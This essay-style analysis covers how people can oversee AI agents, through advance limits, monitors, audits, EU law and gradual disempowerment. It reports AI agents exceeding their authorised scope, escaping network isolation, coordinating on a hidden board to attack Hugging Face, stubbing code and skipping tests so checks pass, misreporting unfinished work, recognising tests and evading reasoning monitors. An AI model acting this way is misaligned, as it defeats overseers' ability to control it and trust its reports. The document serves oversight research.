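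Having a program stand in for the principal seems less promising so far. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models they were comparing, but it matched participants' individual judgements far less well than the participants matched their own. Newer models may do better, but a simulation built from a principal's past statements would have trouble with a question she has never considered.

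### How many cases are enough

A principal who wants to settle her aims needs varied cases more than a large number of them. Suppose ten questions remain unsettled and each comes up in 2% of her agents' decisions. If she reads 50 decisions at random, she will meet about six of the ten questions. With 100 decisions she will meet nearly nine, and with 200, the day's reading in the earlier example, almost all of them. The second hundred adds only about one question. As with audits for violations, the total number of decisions her agents make hardly affects how many she needs to read.

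She also has to recognise a question when she meets it, and she may need to compare cases to do that. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a text-scoring tool built on the view that people find their criteria by working from examples. Its users compare examples that received the same score with examples that received different ones, because a single example does not show which features matter. The group leader would learn more from seeing a refused student and an accepted journalist side by side than from seeing either alone.

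Premise 1 is therefore stronger than it first appeared, since even a perfect drafter cannot write down a decision the principal has not yet made. Premise 2 needs a small change to cover unsettled aims. When an aim is unsettled, the principal has no drift to correct, but an agent will settle the question for her unless someone puts it to her in some form. An invented case may be enough, and neither premise requires her to see every decision.

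A principal who reads a random sample of decisions will probably miss questions that arise very rarely, just as she misses rare violations. When such a question could be serious, such as whether an agent may ever delete a colleague's data to meet a deadline, she would do better to invent a case and decide it before a real one arises.

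## Specifying an AI agent's limits before it acts

A principal can imagine a serious case, decide it in advance, and write her decision into an AI agent's instructions. Baum and colleagues, who devised the example of the research group leader, make the fullest current argument for governing AI agents this way. Before the agent starts, the principal sets the conditions under which it acts, and she revises them after reviewing what it did. They call this anticipatory oversight.

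They think watching the agent is not enough. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of delegating, and some harms build up over many actions, so reviewing only aggregates would reveal them too late. The refusals of students were one such harm, though each refusal was defensible. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it and has good reason to read it. After half a dozen such forwards, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

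The objection to approving every message is stronger than the objection to aggregates. A weekly count of forwarded manuscripts could reveal the problem while it was still small, but she couldn't tell from it how many is too many. The better part of the argument is that reviewers need a standard for judging a pattern, and they don't get one by reviewing more messages.

### Whose reasons the agent follows

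Baum and colleagues take their standard from a 2018 theory of meaningful human control by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The theory sets two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system's behaviour to depend on the relevant people's reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

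A system can respond to some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge perfectly, yet rush a passenger who had planned to get home safely rather than quickly. It responds to the immediate reasons for each manoeuvre but not to the passenger's plan for the journey. The group leader's agent has the same fault. It responds to a full calendar or an unfamiliar name, but would refuse the same students whether or not she cared about supervising them.

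Tracking concerns what the agent would do if her reasons changed, so no single refusal can show whether the agent is tracking them. She could test this before the agent handles real messages by running the same 100 invented messages twice, with and without an instruction that supervising students takes priority. If the agent refuses 12 students both times, it is not tracking her reason. If it refuses 12 without the instruction but only 2 with it, it is responding to the instruction, at least in messages like these.

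Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Veluwenkamp in holding that the reasons to track are those that apply to her, whether or not they motivate her. Many of these come from her roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of her university she must respect its confidentiality rules. This helps with the problem of unsettled aims, because she has a duty to her students even if she has never thought about it. But her roles can conflict, and then she still has to decide what to do. For example, a student might urgently need her on the day a report is due to her funder.

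### What the principal writes down

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which often overlap:

- Purposes state what the agent should pursue and what takes priority when purposes conflict. The group leader might ask it to protect her research time but put supervision first.
- Authorisation boundaries limit the actions, tools, data and contacts it may use. It might book meetings but never send out unpublished work.
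- Considerations are the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as the group's good standing with its collaborators.
- Escalation triggers tell it when to hand a case back to her. These might include an unfamiliar kind of request, or a third refusal to the same student.

The purposes and considerations resemble a commander's intent, but an officer draws on years of training to interpret a short statement. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent needs more of that background written down. They do not expect the agenda to be complete, and they want it to show where the principal is still undecided. They also object to turning it into a closed list of rules, because a fact that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another.

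Some of the four kinds are easier to enforce than others. A program can block a manuscript from leaving the university without understanding why it matters. A trigger for "an unfamiliar kind of request" is harder to enforce because, like management by exception, it relies on the agent to recognise the exception.

### Inspection is part of the proposal

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervising an automated system into five tasks: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues move most of the effort from monitoring and intervening to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterward. The principal specifies the agenda and the agent runs. She then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She may carry out this review at the end of a working day, over a longer period to look for patterns, and again whenever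 her own job changes.

Besides revealing the group leader's unstated expectations, inspection can show where the agent had to choose between considerations she had not ranked. Other people can also object at this stage. A student may think the agent's decision was unfair to her even if the group leader is content with it.

The proposal therefore still requires someone to see the agent's decisions. Unless the group leader's role had already prompted her to mention students, the first version of her agenda would have let the agent refuse them. Inspection would then have revealed the omission, and the revised agenda would have protected students from then on. Baum and colleagues offer a way to need less inspection and use it better, but their own example is evidence for premise 2.

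They also require the software to keep enough of the agent's reasoning for someone to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, in a form short enough for a person to read. A million correct justifications would not meet this requirement if no human could read them. Revisions must also take effect quickly. If a change takes two weeks to reach the agent and the group leader inspects every Friday, she will spend two Fridays judging conduct under instructions she has already replaced.

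### What developers write for their models

Developers write their own governing documents, which apply before any user gives an instruction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them. It leaves much to the model's judgement but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Many defaults can change within those limits.

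In Baum and colleagues' terms, the constitution is strongest on considerations and the Model Spec on authorisation boundaries. The constitution's approach should cope better with cases nobody foresaw, if the model's judgement is good. An order of authority makes it easier for an outsider to say that a model has broken a rule. But neither company could have known that this group leader put students first, so she would still need her own agenda.

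OpenAI's advice to developers using GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it launched in November 2026, is a practical example of part of such an agenda. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests stating the outcome the model should reach and the decisions that need the user. Otherwise, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions, say what it assumed and keep working. It should stop if the task's scope changes substantially, if it is blocked or if the user has to decide something, and it should check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. These are purposes and escalation triggers, and they depend heavily on the model's ability to tell a large change of scope from a small one.

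### Whether the agent stays within its limits

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three means of enforcement, which they want developers to combine:

- Alignment trains the agent to respond to the agenda of its own accord.
- Internal containment builds limits into the agent, such as a gate that controls which tools it can use. In one design they cite, one module works out which actions are permissible, another chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else.
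- External containment surrounds the agent with network restrictions, monitors and procedures that hand control to a person.

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how hard it is to rely on training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

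That is a large improvement on the test, but zero breaches in, say, 100 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 agents each facing one such task would commit about 300 breaches. OpenAI had also modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, and a model can stay within its limits in one kind of case but exceed them in another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains.

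On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

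Jain explained that keeping a model within scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Users want both, but a short instruction rarely specifies how to balance them. If the group leader asks her agent to arrange a meeting this week and the other person's assistant does not answer, she may want it to try another address but not to phone him at home. Some breaches of scope may therefore come from gaps in the instructions, as premise 1 would suggest, but using an unsafe tool is harder to excuse that way.

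The episode counts against the view that stating limits is enough. It also shows that examining a model's decisions before release is useful, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem. The model's own reports were part of that problem, so judging the model by them would have been risky.

GPT-6.2 Astra did reach users. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If later models continue in this direction, principals will learn less from both tests before release and records afterwards.

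Containment can fail too. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent that was supposed to work offline, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that can keep acting during such a delay could do a great deal of harm.

### Who must answer when it fails

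Baum and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which they happen. The examples here apply their types to the group leader's students.

| Type of failure | Example | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students come first | The group leader's |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software did not pass it on in a form the agent could use | The provider's |
| Compliance | The agent had the instruction and refused students anyway | The provider's |
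| Inspection | Nobody compared the refusals with the agenda | The group leader's, or the provider's if the records could not show the pattern |

The results alone are not enough to tell these failures apart, because the student is neglected in all four cases. But the group leader can fix only some of the failures by rewriting her instructions.

Baum and colleagues also hold that the group leader must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability. A student who lost supervision can demand an explanation. The group leader may justify the refusals as correct, or accept that they were wrong but show that she could not reasonably have known about the gap in her agenda. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The provider may also owe an answer, but this does not reduce her obligation.

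The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are not answerable for an action if they had no chance to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that a principal had that chance earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. That earlier chance is a good reason to expect an explanation from her, but it does not show that she had control, since she can owe an explanation for something she could no longer have prevented. Delaware's courts ask less of company directors, who can usually escape liability by showing they made an honest effort, though liability, unlike answerability, means paying damages.

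Baum and colleagues accept that all this could produce an illusion of control, but argue that their framework makes the illusion easier to recognise. They distinguish an agenda that includes reasons from a compliance checklist, and an inspection of a whole course of conduct from the filing of records. They also hold the principal answerable for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

The reply is sound, but it only works if someone notices a problem. An outsider who reads only the agenda cannot tell whether the agent follows it, and a student who does not know that others were refused in the same way may never ask for an explanation. The safeguards against an illusion of control therefore depend on people seeing some of the decisions, or at least the pattern in them.

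Baum and colleagues are stricter than most defenders of delegation. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet their conditions, and they cite a live trial by other researchers that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and nobody can yet provide it, organisations should postpone using those agents. They also limit their account to a single person in charge of one or more agents, so it does not yet cover agents that negotiate with one another or principals that are institutions, such as Congress or a company.

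### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
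- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Under a separate article, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, the duties will not cover many agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk. The group leader's agent probably would not count as high-risk while it only managed her correspondence, but it could if she asked it to sort applications for a job in her group.

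Limits set in advance could not satisfy Article 14 on their own, because overseers must also be able to monitor a system's operation and reverse its output in a particular situation. But the article does not require them to approve every action, so a combination of advance limits, readable records, escalation and a working stop button could plausibly meet it for some agents.

Baum and colleagues argue for such a combination, though parts of their argument are stronger than others. Readable records clearly help someone monitor an agent. Being able to revise the agenda mostly helps with future decisions and does not reverse a rejection an applicant has already received. To reverse that rejection, the overseer needs to learn of the case in time and have a way to undo the decision. Baum and colleagues rely partly on monitors and hand-offs to make this possible, and these have to pick out the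 right cases.

Other writers on the Act are more doubtful. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the Act's approach to oversight as ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply. They also note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard covering human oversight was still a draft.

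Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the duties of its provider. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, an organisation that set careful limits for its agent might take on more legal duties than one that used the agent unchanged.

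## When AI agents outnumber and outpace the people who review them

As agents multiply, it gets harder for people to learn of a decision in time to reverse it, and the companies that build AI agents now run far more of them than their staff could follow. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion of these agents' decisions that month, or about 32 million a day. The earlier example of one person with 10,000 agents assumed only five million decisions a day, though Anthropic has many people to share the work.

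### What reaches a person

Anthropic uses two automated monitors. One screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The other looks at what agents have already done, including behaviour that develops gradually across several of them. Averaged over a week, the company's figures come to roughly this:

| Stage | Number per week |
|---|---|
| Decisions the first monitor screens | 226 million |
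| Decisions it blocks (one in 47,000) | 4,800 |
| Transcripts the second monitor flags for more automated review | 100,000 |
| Cases that reach a person | 50 |

If a transcript takes half an hour to read, 1,250 people working full time could read all the flagged ones, and one person could read the 50 cases in 25 hours. Anthropic could therefore have people read many more cases than they do, and the number they read is low partly because of a judgement about what is worth their time.

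These figures count against premise 4 as it stands. Automated monitoring can keep pace with the agents because a company that runs more agents can also run more monitors. Monitoring uses computing power that could go to other work. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work of all kinds. The company called this figure conservative because it left out work that helped safety and capability equally.

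But a monitor can look at everything and still miss a lot. The first monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions in August. It may have missed 3,000 others that it should have blocked, or 189,000, and the published rate of one in 47,000 would be the same. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of these measures gives the share of bad actions that a monitor catches.

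A random audit of the decisions the monitor let through could show which case is closer to the truth. If the monitor had missed 189,000, ten people each reading 200 decisions a day would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within eight working days.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

Bun is a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines and the translation took 11 days. He ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he is not a neutral witness.

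The change added about a million lines. A careful reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read them all. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so they produced an hour's reading every 23 seconds.

Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he gave most of his attention to the process that produced it. He read the translation guide the agents would follow and tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. While the workflows ran, he read their output and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

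For example, Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, meaning that the computer accepts it as a valid program. Some did this by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both practices stopped within a few hours. One new instruction corrected dozens of agents, as Ashby's account of amplification would suggest. But reviewing agents were already checking each change, and a person still had to notice the pattern and tell them it was wrong.

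Sumner also learned which limits he had to enforce. Some tests used so much memory and disk space that they disrupted other work on the machine. He writes that this needed stronger isolation than "please", so he had the operating system cap what each could use. Even then, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Bun was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests made over a million separate checks on each of three operating systems. In Ouchi's terms, Sumner could measure results very well. He also checked that the tests were running, since an agent could have made the test suite pass by skipping them.

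Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults. In one case, an agent set a limit to a temporary value and labeled it as a placeholder in a comment. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests passed, but anyone who read the comment could have seen that the work was unfinished. This gives premise 3 a little support, even in a case where the outcome measure was excellent.

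Sumner's team has since fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to translate it by hand. On this evidence, one person can supervise a very large job without reading most of it, if they can test the results and keep sampling the work.

The job also had stages where he could stop. He could abandon the trial on three files without losing much, and after merging the new code into the project, he held back the official release until he was more confident. Many researchers recommend that humans make decisions at chosen points like these. Such checks work best when mistakes are still reversible at each stage. The research group leader's agent has no comparable release stage, because every refusal goes straight to a student.

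### When people do review

Coding agents give reviewers more work even if the number of staff stays the same. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers each produced, on average, eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to deal with all the code, whether or not it is useful. At the same reading speed, someone who used to review all of a colleague's code in an hour a day would now need eight hours.

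Automated review can take over some of the reviewing. An automated reviewer at Anthropic would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. All of those bugs had got past the checks the company was using at the time.

Even people who look at an agent's work may review it badly. Mitchell and colleagues describe several reasons besides the fatigue of approving request after request. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots in flight simulators made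 errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them or missed a problem, even though they had the information to catch the failure.

Better agents can make review harder. If one in 200 decisions is wrong, a reviewer who reads 200 a day comes across about one mistake a day. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, she comes across one about every ten working weeks, and has to stay alert through some 10,000 correct decisions to catch it.

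She may also lose the ability to recognise it. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Sumner could judge the translation of Bun because he had spent a year writing the first version himself, before language models could help. An engineer who had only supervised agents would not have that experience.

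Mitchell and colleagues suggest training overseers to notice their own fatigue, rotating them, and building pauses into the software. The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. These remedies take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. The argument about lost skill is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or short studies of AI use. Such evidence cannot show how quickly someone who supervises agents for years will lose the skill to judge them.

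Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could feed back into training. If a developer trains its next model on users' approvals, that model could learn to repeat a fault that a tired user approved.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a graph, in a way that scientists would accept. The laboratory's researchers set the conditions beforehand, run the agents without watching them work, and then examine the outputs and logs. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

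A scientific claim depends on its method, so the result alone is not enough to review it. A biologist who removes unusual measurements from her data has to be able to say why each one was an error. An agent may remove the same measurements for no defensible reason and draw an identical graph. A reviewer would have to see what the agent did to know whether the graph was evidence of anything.

Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, and have enough control to intervene in time. They call oversight without these nominal, which is similar to premise 5. A pause button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it. But the laboratory's own practice is evidence that review can work, because its researchers found the faults by examining selected work afterwards, using criteria and records. The case against constant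 approval is therefore much stronger than the case against inspection.

### Whether a monitor's report counts as seeing

If people can read only a few cases, they depend on monitors for information about the rest. Suppose the research group leader has a second program check her agent's refusals and report each week. The program might report that the agent declined 40 meetings, all in line with her instructions, or that it declined 40 meetings, 31 of them with students. She has read no refusals in either case, but she can use the second report to compare what the agent did with what she wants. The first report shows only that the refusals passed a test she wrote without thinking of students.

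Reading a monitor's report can count as seeing decisions if the report describes what the agent chose in enough detail for the principal to disagree with the choice. A verdict, a score or a count of blocked actions is closer to an outcome measure. If the monitor reports nothing about a decision, the principal learns only that the decision did not trigger an alarm.

She also needs some reason to believe the report. She could check a few of the records behind it herself. That makes the monitor one more agent for her to oversee, but using it can still be worthwhile because she can test one monitor much more thoroughly than 30,000 agents.

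A monitor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Sumner kept his reviewing agents separate from those that wrote the code, because he found that an agent tends to favour its own work. Separating them helps with that bias, but not when both agents misread something in the same way.

The public relies on reports like METR's review of Anthropic, published in November 2026, to learn what happens inside AI companies. The review, based on internal data and staff interviews, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing others how to speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't fully see, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders,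 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. This would give outsiders a better view, though the public would still see only what the evaluators were free to publish.

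It is still unknown whether oversight can keep pace as AI speeds up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures to find out. Agents could also speed up work on oversight. The Next Web reports that in a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents working on an open-ended AI safety problem closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. That was a single project with a clear score, which many questions about oversight lack.

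### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR reported in August, after a brief independent investigation, that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they did so more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

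The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The victim's disclosure resembles the fire alarms that Congress relies on, and it worked because Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in.

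Reading every message would have taken one person 146 eight-hour days at one a minute, but the number of messages does not explain the delay. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a single message was enough to show that this limit had failed. A small audit could also have worked. Because 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, reading everything done by three randomly chosen agents would have given a 93% chance of including at least one attacker. The audit would have had to happen within days to be of much use.

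Enough of a record survived for METR to count the messages afterwards, so OpenAI was closer to the director who receives a copy of every decision and reads none than to one who has no way to look. The incident supports the view that setting a limit is not enough. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, because catching this did not require an alarm or an audit to process the full volume.

It was also a comparatively easy case to govern, because one organisation ran all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this kind of deployment from those where agents from several organisations interact and no single organisation can inspect or stop them all. The paper also warns that agents may hide their coordination from monitors, or communicate in ways that people can no longer read. An investigator in a future case may have a record of 70,000 messages and not be able to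 understand them.

According to CNA, OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and in September it said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six. These reports give outsiders more to examine, but they can cover only behaviour that OpenAI has noticed.

### Losing influence to loyal agents

OpenAI's agents broke their limits, but people might lose influence even if every agent kept to its limits and did what its own principal wanted. The argument for this is called gradual disempowerment.

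One argument is that people could lose influence over companies and governments even if no AI agent disobeys anyone. It starts from the claim that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers and taxpayers. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that need weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to people whose wages it no longer taxes. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position through politics.

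Suppose ten lenders use AI agents to decide on loans and employ people to review the refusals, which adds 2% to their costs. All ten boards want to keep the reviewers. Then one lender, short of money, dismisses its reviewers and cuts its prices. The other lenders' agents tell their boards, correctly, that they will lose customers unless they do the same. Within a year, nobody at any of the ten lenders reviews refusals. Every agent gave honest advice, and every board saw and approved the decision to dismiss its reviewers.

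Loyal agents might warn their principals where this was leading, but a board that knows exactly what will happen still loses customers if it acts alone. Applicants have the most to lose, and the lenders' agents do not work for them, so an agent can be completely loyal to its lender without ever warning the people it refuses.

Warnings could still help the boards act together, for example by jointly asking the government to require every lender to keep its reviewers. The agents could even draft the rule. This depends on the government still responding to people. If the argument is right, that responsiveness will weaken, so an early warning would be much more useful than a late one.

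Other critics doubt that losing relative power would make people worse off. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions without anyone needing their work, and people who owned shares in AI companies might do the same. But that depends on their property rights lasting, and the laws that protect retired people come from governments that still need their votes. The argument remains a forecast because nobody has observed the whole process it describes, although the competitive pressure in the lending example is familiar.

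If the argument is right, a principal can see every decision her own agents make and still miss what is happening. The research group leader needed a count of refusals across a whole week to notice her students. An applicant who wanted to know whether any lender still reviewed its refusals would need figures from all ten lenders, and no lender's board has the authority to collect them.
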